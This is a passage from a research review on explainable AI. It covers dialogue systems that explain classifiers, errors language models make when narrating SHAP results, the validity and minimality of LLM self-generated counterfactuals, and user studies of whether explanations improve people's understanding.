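Health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data and reach their own conclusion.

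A typical question was "Is glucose more important than age for the model's predictions for data point 49?" Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for an individual prediction. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, switch to local explanations and select the right patient. With TalkToModel, they could type the question almost word for word. The study is good evidence that typing a question is easier than finding the right panel, at least for questions that already have a definite answer. Its language models are now very old, so their parsing accuracy is weak evidence about current systems.

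### SimXAI

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, replaced the parser, the grammar and the templates with a single language model trained to call tools. The model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and they did not train it further. For each question, SimXAI goes through this loop:

1. The language model decides whether the question needs a tool. If not, it answers from its own knowledge.
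2. It chooses one of the available functions.
3. It fills in the function's inputs from the question. If something is missing, it looks for it earlier in the dialogue, and if it isn't there, it asks the person.
4. The system calls the function, which computes the result.
5. The language model words the result as a reply.

Nguyen and colleagues based the functions on the question bank. There are eleven:

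| Subject | What the functions return |
|---|---|
| One output | The prediction; why the classifier made it; why it did not give the class the person expected |
| Changes to the input | How to reach another class; which changes would keep the current class; what a given change would do |
| The classifier as a whole | Its general behaviour; its performance; its training, strengths and limitations |
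| Background | Information about the data; the meaning of the outputs |

None of the functions reports how accurate an explanation is, though 24 of the 26 practitioners had wanted this. SimXAI also has no explanation methods of its own. The system it is added to has to supply them, and SimXAI does not check their quality.

SimXAI chose the right function 86% of the time on single questions, 88% on short exchanges, and 92.5% and 96% on two sets of longer dialogues. These figures are not directly comparable with TalkToModel's parsing accuracy, because they cover only the choice of function, not its inputs. Another language model wrote the longer dialogues, and the two sets together contain only 71 questions. Five members of the research group rated the realism of these dialogues 3.75 out of 5 on average.

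Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the model's replies correctly reported the results it received from the functions. The replies did so in 93.6% of cases for a sentiment classifier and 91.5% for one that predicts heart rate, so the model still misreported roughly one result in thirteen.

#### The comparison with TalkToModel

Thirty lay people used both the original TalkToModel and a version in which SimXAI handled the conversation. Both versions used the same diabetes classifier and explanation methods. Participants answered nine multiple-choice questions with each version.

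| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns in the conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Preferred | 16.7% | 80.0% |

The main text gives only the first row of accuracy figures, and the second is in the appendix. The advantage is about the same size in both rows, because participants chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each version.

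The handling of follow-up questions explains at least some of the difference between TalkToModel and SimXAI. In one example, a person asked what the prediction would be with a glucose level of 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and predicted diabetes. SimXAI correctly interpreted "it" as glucose, and the prediction was no diabetes.

TalkToModel did much worse here than in its own study, also on diabetes data, where health workers were right on 91.8% of the questions they answered. Both the participants and the questions differed between the studies. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included some questions that needed several turns, which TalkToModel handles poorly. The size of SimXAI's advantage therefore depends partly on how often people ask such questions in practice.

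Both studies measured whether people could get answers from a system. Participants looked up the number of features in the dataset, a patient's glucose level, the most important feature for a prediction, or the prediction after a given change. They could use the system throughout, so someone could score 100% without learning anything about how the classifier works. Measuring what people learn requires a different kind of test, such as the experiment on dialogue and understanding by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues.

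### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how the classifier behaves. A dialogue system's answer is faithful to the tool output if it correctly reports what the explanation method returned. SimXAI's scores of 93.6% and 91.5% measure only faithfulness to the tool output.

A reply can report the explanation tool's output accurately but describe the classifier wrongly, or it can misreport output that is correct. Suppose the invented lender uses the decision tree from earlier, and the tool measures importance by the slope of the score at the applicant's position. The tool returns zero for every feature, and the system replies, "Your income, debt and time in the job were not important to this decision." The reply matches the tool's output but is false of the classifier, since an income of 45 would have led to approval. In the opposite case,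 SHAP correctly shows that low income counted against the applicant, but the language model writes that it counted in their favour.

The applicant cannot tell these cases from a correct answer, because they see only a well-written sentence. A developer can check whether the reply is faithful to the tool output by comparing the two. Checking faithfulness to the model requires going back to the classifier. This is easy for a counterfactual, since running the new input shows whether the class changes, but harder for an attribution list. What-if answers are the safest in this respect, because the tool output is the classifier's own output. The remaining risks are that the system misreads the question or misreports the result.

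An answer can have both kinds of faithfulness and still be useless to the person who asked. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a 72-year-old woman whose health app suggests that she talk to her doctor. She asks what the worry is, and the app lists her average blood pressure, the frequency of her fatigue and a medication adherence score of 61%. The answer is accurate but confuses her, and she does not mention it at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai also describe a travel assistant that justifies its recommendation by referring to what the user said earlier. The user finds this convincing but cannot tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation. Both scenarios are adapted from earlier research and are not findings, but they show why fluency is a poor guide to an explanation's quality.

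### What language models get wrong

Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template answers with answers written by a language model in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025). They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study about credit and diabetes classifiers, in which a system had answered people's questions with templates. One of OpenAI's GPT-4 models then wrote a new answer to each question. It was given the explanation and the dialogue so far and told to use nothing else. Nine experts and 11 lay people rated both answers from 1 to 5.

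Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. On factual correctness, the experts disagreed with that verdict:

| Experts' ratings of factual correctness | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Background knowledge about the domain | 4.52 | 4.60 |

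The language model did well when the explanation was already text and badly when it had to interpret numbers. The SHAP results came from a bar chart whose axis the researchers had flipped to make it easier for lay people to read. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes used the usual meaning of the colours and so reported a feature's effect backwards. With counterfactuals, it sometimes added assumptions or left out one of the conditions.

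Lay people's ratings of correctness did not differ significantly between the templates (3.59) and the language model (3.79). They preferred the language model's answers even for SHAP, where the experts found the most errors.

The exact ratings deserve little weight. Agreement between raters on factual correctness was close to zero in both groups, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three most consistent raters. A technical fault prevented some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. The study included only five exchanges for each kind of explanation.

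Studies that compare the text directly with the SHAP values avoid the problem of disagreeing raters and have found a pattern in the errors. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a test in which language models wrote up manipulated SHAP tables. In data on students' grades, the models most often made errors about the number of courses a student had failed before. They tended to change this feature's effect to the more intuitive one, apparently because it is hard to explain how more failures could improve a student's predicted result.

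The same thing happens with genuine SHAP values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that several language models stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but made more mistakes about the direction of a feature's effect. In 86% of those mistakes, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. German credit data had the most errors of this kind, mainly because some values, such as having no checking account, sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour. The two most expensive models made the fewest errors overall.

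A credit applicant who is told that not having a checking account counted against them may well open one. In the German credit example of Günther and colleagues, opening one would have invalidated the lender's advice.

These errors also do the most damage where explanations are most valuable, which is in finding a classifier's flaws. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's flaw because the word "Posting" made no sense as evidence of atheism. A language model that makes strange explanations sound reasonable can hide such flaws from developers and auditors.

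### Checking the wording or doing without it

One remedy is to check each text before anyone sees it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the rank, direction and value that a text gives for each feature. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. This check can catch a text that reverses a feature's effect, but it does not test whether the SHAP table itself describes the classifier well.

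Another approach is to keep the results away from the language model. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool-calling system for models of energy consumption. The system chose exactly the right function calls for 74% to 94% of test questions, depending on the language model. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a version for a heart-disease classifier, in which the language model only chooses the functions and announces what it is about to do. The results go straight into templates on the person's screen. This protects patients' data and prevents the language model from misreporting results, because it never receives them.

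The model can still call the wrong function or give it the wrong inputs. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 turns, and the models got both the functions and the inputs right in 72% to 90% of them. When a person did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it, so the template would display an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's prediction.

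Barbu and colleagues also asked people with healthcare backgrounds to use both this system and a dashboard. They recruited ten but excluded five, mostly because they appeared to have used AI to fill in the questionnaire or to be interested only in the payment. When asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the remaining five answered correctly with the dialogue system, but with the dashboard all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The three participants who agreed to an interview all still wanted a combination of the two. Five participants are too few to establish which is better.

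When asked what kind of model was predicting heart disease, one participant named Gemini, the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. A dashboard is unlikely to cause this mistake. Someone who confuses the two models may trust the classifier because the conversation is good, so Barbu and colleagues recommend that the interface make clear which component does what.

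## Language models that explain their own classifications

Sometimes the language model that runs the conversation is also the classifier. A lender could describe an applicant in a paragraph, ask a general-purpose language model whether to approve the loan, and then ask it what would have changed its answer. The model generates this reply as text, just as it generated the decision, rather than using SHAP or a counterfactual search. The reply can therefore sound plausible without being faithful to the model.

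A self-generated counterfactual is a version of the input that a language model has edited in a way meant to change its own classification. It has a practical advantage over a list of reasons because anyone with access to the model can test it.

### Testing in a fresh session

The test has three steps:

1. Give the model the input and record the class.
2. Ask the model to edit the input as little as possible so that its answer would change.
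3. Open a fresh session, with no record of the earlier exchange, and ask the model to classify the edited input.

The counterfactual is valid if the model now gives the intended class. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have been enough.

When a model is tested on its own edit in the same session, its context still includes the answer the edit was supposed to produce. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would become a particular number. The four larger models gave that number for only 0% to 13% of the rewritten problems in a fresh session, compared with 54% to 86% when the earlier exchange was still in context.

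Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, illustrate the test with a one-sentence film review and two edits of it:

| Text | Class | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience. | Negative | |
| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | Positive | 7 |
| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | Positive | 3 |

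The model produced the seven-word edit when asked only for a counterfactual. It produced the three-word edit when asked to list the words behind its answer first and then change only those. Both edits are valid, but the first changes 64% of the original eleven words and the second changes 27%.

Even the three-word edit may not be minimal. There are six ways to make only one or two of its three changes, and each would have to be tested in a fresh session. If the model classified "engaging, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as positive, the other two changes would be unnecessary. Proving that no smaller edit exists is not feasible for free text, because there are too many possible sentences to try.

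### Edits that are too large or too small

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These are the percentages of valid counterfactuals from the four larger ones, when asked without any special guidance:

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral Small 24B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 94 | 99 | 98 | 92 |
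| Decisions about people, such as loans | 90 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88 | 75 | 82 | 77 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 87 | 23 | 84 | 72 |
| Income above $50,000 | 67 | 100 | 53 | 34 |
| School maths problems | 13 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A high rate is less impressive if the edits are large. To measure minimality exactly, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used three small tasks: predicting income, house prices and heart disease from two to four features each. They had each model classify every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. This mapped the model's whole decision boundary, so they could compare each counterfactual it offered with the nearest valid one.

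Their distance is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 2,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 1 floor costs less than $1.5 million, and that the nearest valid counterfactual is the same house with 6,000 square feet. Area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the distance is (4,000/9,500)/4 ≈ 0.11. If the model instead gives the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is about 0.75. The excess distance is the difference between the unrounded distances, about 0.65.

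This example is realistic. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it offered the largest possible house 46% of the time. That is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually made the opposite mistake:

| | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
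| Valid, house prices, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15% |
| Excess distance of valid answers, o3 | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Exactly the nearest, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |

A loan applicant would make unnecessary effort if the suggested edit were too large, and would be refused again if it were too small. In checks on Llama 3.3 70B, neither rewording the prompts in twenty ways nor changing the distance measure removed this trade-off. The other models tested were Gemma 2 27B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. The more capable models did not do consistently better, but all the models tested are now several generations old.

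Among smaller models, validity increases with size. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, validity rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across both of their tasks, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within the same family, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

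Asking the model to name the important words first, as in the three-word edit above, can make a counterfactual look better than it is. In most of Kalyvas and colleagues' comparisons, this prompt produced the smallest edits and the most overlap with words that people marked as important. But compared with the plain request, it lowered validity for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

### Repairing counterfactuals with feedback

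*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method in which a language model edits a text and a separate classifier checks whether its class has changed. The classifier is BERT, a small language model that can sort texts into classes but cannot hold a conversation. If the class has not changed, the editing model receives feedback and tries again. The loop stops at the first valid counterfactual or after a fixed number of attempts.

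The feedback can be BERT's confidence in its class, the words ranked most important by a method such as SHAP or LIME, or the editing model's written critique of its own attempt. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written critiques as feedback, 90% of the edits to news articles changed the predicted topic, compared with 42% to 64% for three earlier methods. For film reviews, 99.6% of the edits changed the predicted class, compared with 89% to 92% for the earlier methods. Across all settings, validity (the share of edits that change the prediction) was 79% higher in relative terms than with the earlier methods, while similarity to the original text was 5% lower.

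Most of this gain seems to come from checking and trying again rather than from the content of the feedback. With a smaller editing model, OLMo2-7B, the loop reached 74% on news articles without any feedback, while the earlier methods reached 31% to 51%. Feedback pointing to the words SHAP ranked most important raised this to 80%, but feedback pointing to random words raised it to 79%. Random words did slightly better than SHAP on film reviews and clearly better on one version of a logic task. Stopping at the first success also matters, because further editing sometimes made a valid counterfactual invalid again.

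Three people rated the counterfactuals for ten news articles on a six-point scale. iFlip's average scores for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility were between 4.8 and 5.1, while those for two of the earlier methods were between 2.7 and 3.4. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters and articles. Nobody tested whether the raters understood BERT any better.

The same loop could repair a language model's counterfactuals about its own classifications, with a fresh session of the model replacing BERT. The person would get a counterfactual that has passed the test, but it would come from a search rather than from what the model could report about itself unaided.

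### Predicting answers from an explanation

Most self-explanations are free text and do not propose an edited input that could be fed back to the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging these explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is whether someone who reads the explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Here "counterfactual" means only that the input differs from the original, and the answer may stay the same.

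In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not. Although the explanation is a reasonable claim about Morocco, it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers related questions.

Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer the explanation implied, if any. The precision of the explanation is

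$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x') = f(x')\,]$$

Here C is the set of questions for which the explanation implies an answer, g(x′) is the reader's prediction, and f(x′) is the model's answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C are more varied. The explanation "people don't eat meat" implies answers to more kinds of question than "Muslims don't eat pork" does.

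Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers. It was not much higher when the model reasoned before answering than when it justified the answer afterwards. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanation, so training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would do with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

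$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, from health data to moral dilemmas. Five language models acted as the reader. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. It averaged 43% on diabetes data and 6% on moral dilemmas.

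Some explanations misled readers. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

The evidence for human readers is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance with 700 questions. Average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had produced the related questions. Results from one set of questions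 may therefore not carry over to another.

The method also needs changes for longer outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that a reader might predict that a news summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not predict the summary's exact words.

### Lack of self-knowledge or a hard editing task?

When a self-generated counterfactual fails, the model may be unable to predict its own answers, or it may just be unable to find a suitable edit. In one maths problem, a box holds 2 pounds of sweets, and someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which gives 16. Llama 3.1 70B had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and in a fresh session the model answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked,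 but finding it means solving an equation, so failures like this are poor evidence about self-knowledge.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for their results. On the income task, 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the classification prompt, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main problem. Measuring distance was not the main problem for the reasoning models either, since they picked the nearest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The other models did so only 58% to 72% of the time, so errors in calculating distance may explain some of their failures.

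Mayne, Kearns and colleagues then read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts and found no attempt to predict its own answers. The texts often referred to the classifier as if it were a different model. Telling the model to predict its own answer to each candidate edit raised validity only from 21% to 23%. This suggests that the model predicts its own answers poorly, but the evidence comes from one model on one task, and the model still had to search for an edit. They leave open whether the limitation is fundamental.

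A cleaner test gives the model an edit and has it predict only whether its answer would change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built thousands of such questions from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Training models on questions like "Would renaming the parameters change your description?" made them better at predicting the effects of edits in new settings, including prompts from a different source.

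Training a model to explain its own classifications can do more than teach it to repeat fixed answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint from the user. The training also changed some of the model's answers, so part of the training data no longer matched its behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. This happened only when the training also kept the model's answers close to the original ones.

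These results suggest that language models can probably predict themselves to some extent. Researchers still disagree about whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 34.2% to 31.2% for Qwen 3. Self-explanations therefore had a small advantage, but another model's explanations provided most of the gain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that, after training, Qwen3-8B was the best model at predicting how changes to Qwen3-8B's internal activity would affect its output.

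Such an advantage could have less striking explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model could work out the answer it would give and then report on it, without any insight into how it got there. In the tests that paper examined, a simple linear classifier given only a numerical representation of the input did as well as the model.

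A valid counterfactual doesn't prove self-knowledge either. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would probably change the output of any competent sentiment classifier, so a model could suggest this edit from general knowledge of film reviews. An applicant doesn't need to know where a suggestion came from, as long as someone tests the edited application on the model before the applicant acts on it.

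## Do people understand the classifier better?

A valid counterfactual can be useful to someone who learns nothing else about the classifier. But explanations are also supposed to help people understand a classifier well enough to anticipate its decisions in other cases. Experiments on whether they do have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measure understanding in different ways.

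### Predicting, changing and rating

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts what the classifier will output. In counterfactual simulation, a person has to change an input so that the output changes. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, score the two tasks as follows:

$$\text{forward accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,p_k = h(x_k)\,]$$

$$\text{counterfactual accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,h(x'_k) \neq h(x_k)\,]$$

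Here x_k is the input in trial k, h(x_k) is the classifier's output for it, p_k is the person's prediction, and x′_k is the person's changed version of the input. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. (What Hong and Roth call counterfactual simulation is forward simulation in this sense, because the person predicts an output and does not choose the change.)

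Many studies also use self-report, in which people rate how well they think they understand the classifier.

These measures can give different results for the same person. Suppose someone has learned only that the invented lender favours high incomes, low debts and a long time in the job. They will correctly predict approval for an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 2 and 8 years in the job, who scores 2.4. But if they have to get the refused applicant approved by changing one feature, they might clear the debt, which leaves the score at −0.3. A rough idea of which way each feature counts is often enough to predict an output, but changing the output also requires some idea of how much each feature counts. Someone who has never tested their idea of the classifier can also feel sure of it whether or not it is right.

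*Conversational Explanations* describes a test in which people study five example explanations and choose which of three classifiers will be most accurate on new data. This is a different skill from predicting a classifier's outputs, since someone could choose correctly without being able to predict any of them.

### Changing an output is harder than predicting it

Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave both simulation tasks to the same people. They trained one neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six features. Each explanation described a whole network rather than a single output. Some participants saw weights, like those in the loan score, some saw the rules of a small decision tree, and the rest saw a mixture.

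Each of the 340 participants made 40 predictions, with feedback after each one. They then tried to change the network's output for 40 inputs by changing one feature at a time. In some trials they could see the explanation, and in others they had to remember it. Another 300 people had failed a comprehension check, so the participants probably understood the explanations better than the general public would.

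With the rules in view, participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. When they had to remember the rules, they predicted 63.9% correctly on both datasets. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, but even participants who could see them predicted only 65.6% of the mushroom outputs correctly, far fewer than those who could see the rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the mushroom data, in which the features have a less linear relationship with the output.

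Participants did much worse at changing outputs than at predicting them. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. These figures are not directly comparable with the prediction scores, because guessing between two equally common classes is right half the time, while a random change to an input may hardly ever succeed. Changing an output also takes more steps, since a person must work out how far the input is from the decision boundary, choose a feature, and decide how much to change it.

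In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud as they did this. Some calculated the change they needed from the weights. Others moved the feature at the top of the tree past its threshold, or repeated a change from an earlier trial without knowing whether it had worked. Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted a computer model of human reasoning to the results of the main study. They used it to estimate that people with rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, and that this strategy was the least accurate.

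The explanations themselves caused some of the failures. The weights and rules came from simple models that agreed with the network on 90% of the inputs in the study but had different decision boundaries. A participant could follow the explanation correctly by moving a feature just past the tree's threshold and still not change the network's output. In the computer model, larger changes succeeded more often for this reason. A counterfactual search avoids the problem if it checks each result on the classifier itself.

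### Do counterfactuals help people predict?

A counterfactual explanation gives people the answer to the harder of the two tasks. It might also help them learn enough about the decision boundary to predict outputs for new inputs. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 online participants and a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking duration, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full.

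Participants first judged 40 cases. After each one, they saw the app's answer and, depending on their group, one of three kinds of sentence:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units |
| Control | John is over the limit |

They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The causal sentence resembles a reason code because it includes a decisive feature but not the change that would have altered the decision.

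Across all 80 cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounted to fewer than four extra correct answers per person. The experiment is weak evidence that counterfactuals help people predict, and it does not show that they help more than naming the decisive feature does.

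The groups' ratings differed more clearly. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group (27.8 compared with 22.8 on the summed scale) and trusted the app more (26.2 compared with 20.2). The control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The causal group predicted the app's output about as well as the others, even though someone judging by these ratings would conclude that causal explanations are much worse than counterfactuals and perhaps worse than no explanation.

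#### Features with two values and features with many

From the first 40 cases to the second 40, accuracy improved for gender and stomach fullness but not for units, weight or drinking time. This pattern did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the explanations probably did not cause it. Warren and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how many values a feature takes. Drinking time and weight, which had 60 and 36 different values in their cases, had the lowest accuracy in the second phase.

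People learn less from a counterfactual about a number than from one about a feature with only two values. Someone told that a full stomach would have changed the result knows everything about that feature in that case, because there is only one alternative, but someone told that an income of 52 would have led to approval knows only one point on a long scale, and the income needed will be different for an applicant with a different debt. Yet Warren and colleagues found no method for generating counterfactuals that favours features with few values.

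### Ranges and single values

An interval counterfactual gives a range of values instead of a single one, so it might teach people more. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 236 online participants, using a random forest that predicts Dutch house prices. Because the model outputs a price and not a class, the counterfactuals described changes that would lower the prediction by 50,000. Each participant saw either SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation.

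In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They found out the right answers after each trial.

When people could see the model's prediction, those given intervals made significantly smaller errors than those given no explanation. Single values and SHAP had no significant effect. On a standardised scale, intervals reduced the error by about 0.16, single values by 0.12 and SHAP by 0.10. No two kinds of explanation differed significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior.

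When the prediction was hidden, the four groups estimated both the price and the model's prediction about equally well. The study therefore offers no evidence that any of the explanations improved forward simulation, the ability to predict the model's output.

The result for intervals may have more to do with trust in the model than with understanding. Participants' own estimates tended to be less accurate than the model's, so anyone who stayed close to the displayed prediction would have done well. In the last part of the study, participants could make an estimate themselves or leave it to the model. Only the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, and only when all the features of the house were visible. The same tendency to rely on the model could have reduced their errors in the first 20 trials.

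### Control over the search

Another idea is to let people steer the counterfactual search. For instance, someone could rule out changes to income and see what else would alter the decision. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, point out that in earlier experiments on interactive explanations, the interactive group often received more information, so any benefit might have come from the extra information. They tried to give all participants equivalent information.

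The participants were 64 students, nearly all of whom knew little or nothing about explainable AI. A random forest classified artificial data with five features, labelled A to E so that nobody could use everyday knowledge. Only A, B and C affected the class. For 30 minutes, the students could pick any of ten inputs and generate sets of ten counterfactuals with a version of DiCE, as often as they liked. One group always used the same search settings. A second group used settings that the system changed at random. The third group had sliders that could make changes to a feature more or less likely, or rule them out.

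Afterwards, the students identified the features that mattered, predicted the class of new inputs, and chose the change most likely to reverse a classification.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
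| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but did not understand the classifier measurably better. They also felt they understood it less. Kölmel and colleagues relate the higher self-ratings of students with fixed settings to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. Students with sliders may have noticed more things they could not explain.

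With about 21 students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The classifier was also simple enough for all groups to score well, which left little room for improvement. Everyone saw counterfactuals, so the results do not show whether counterfactuals helped. Kölmel and colleagues mention another experiment, about loan applications, in which people understood more after exploring several counterfactuals than after seeing one. Seeing more counterfactuals may therefore help, even if controlling the search does not.

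### What people read into an explanation

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK to judge two statements about each of four kinds of explanation. One statement followed from the explanation or contradicted it. The other concerned something the explanation left open, so the right answer was "cannot infer". The explanations were for either a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicts the risk of a disease.

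In one example, the counterfactual gave values of glucose and body mass index at which a high-risk patient would have been at low risk. It left open how important these two features were for the patient's result. The feature importance chart showed how much each feature mattered to the model overall, but not whether a higher value would raise or lower the risk. (Unlike LIME and SHAP attributions, it did not explain an individual output.)

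Participants judged the information in the explanation correctly this often:

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Map of the output as two features vary | 85% |
| Feature importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% |

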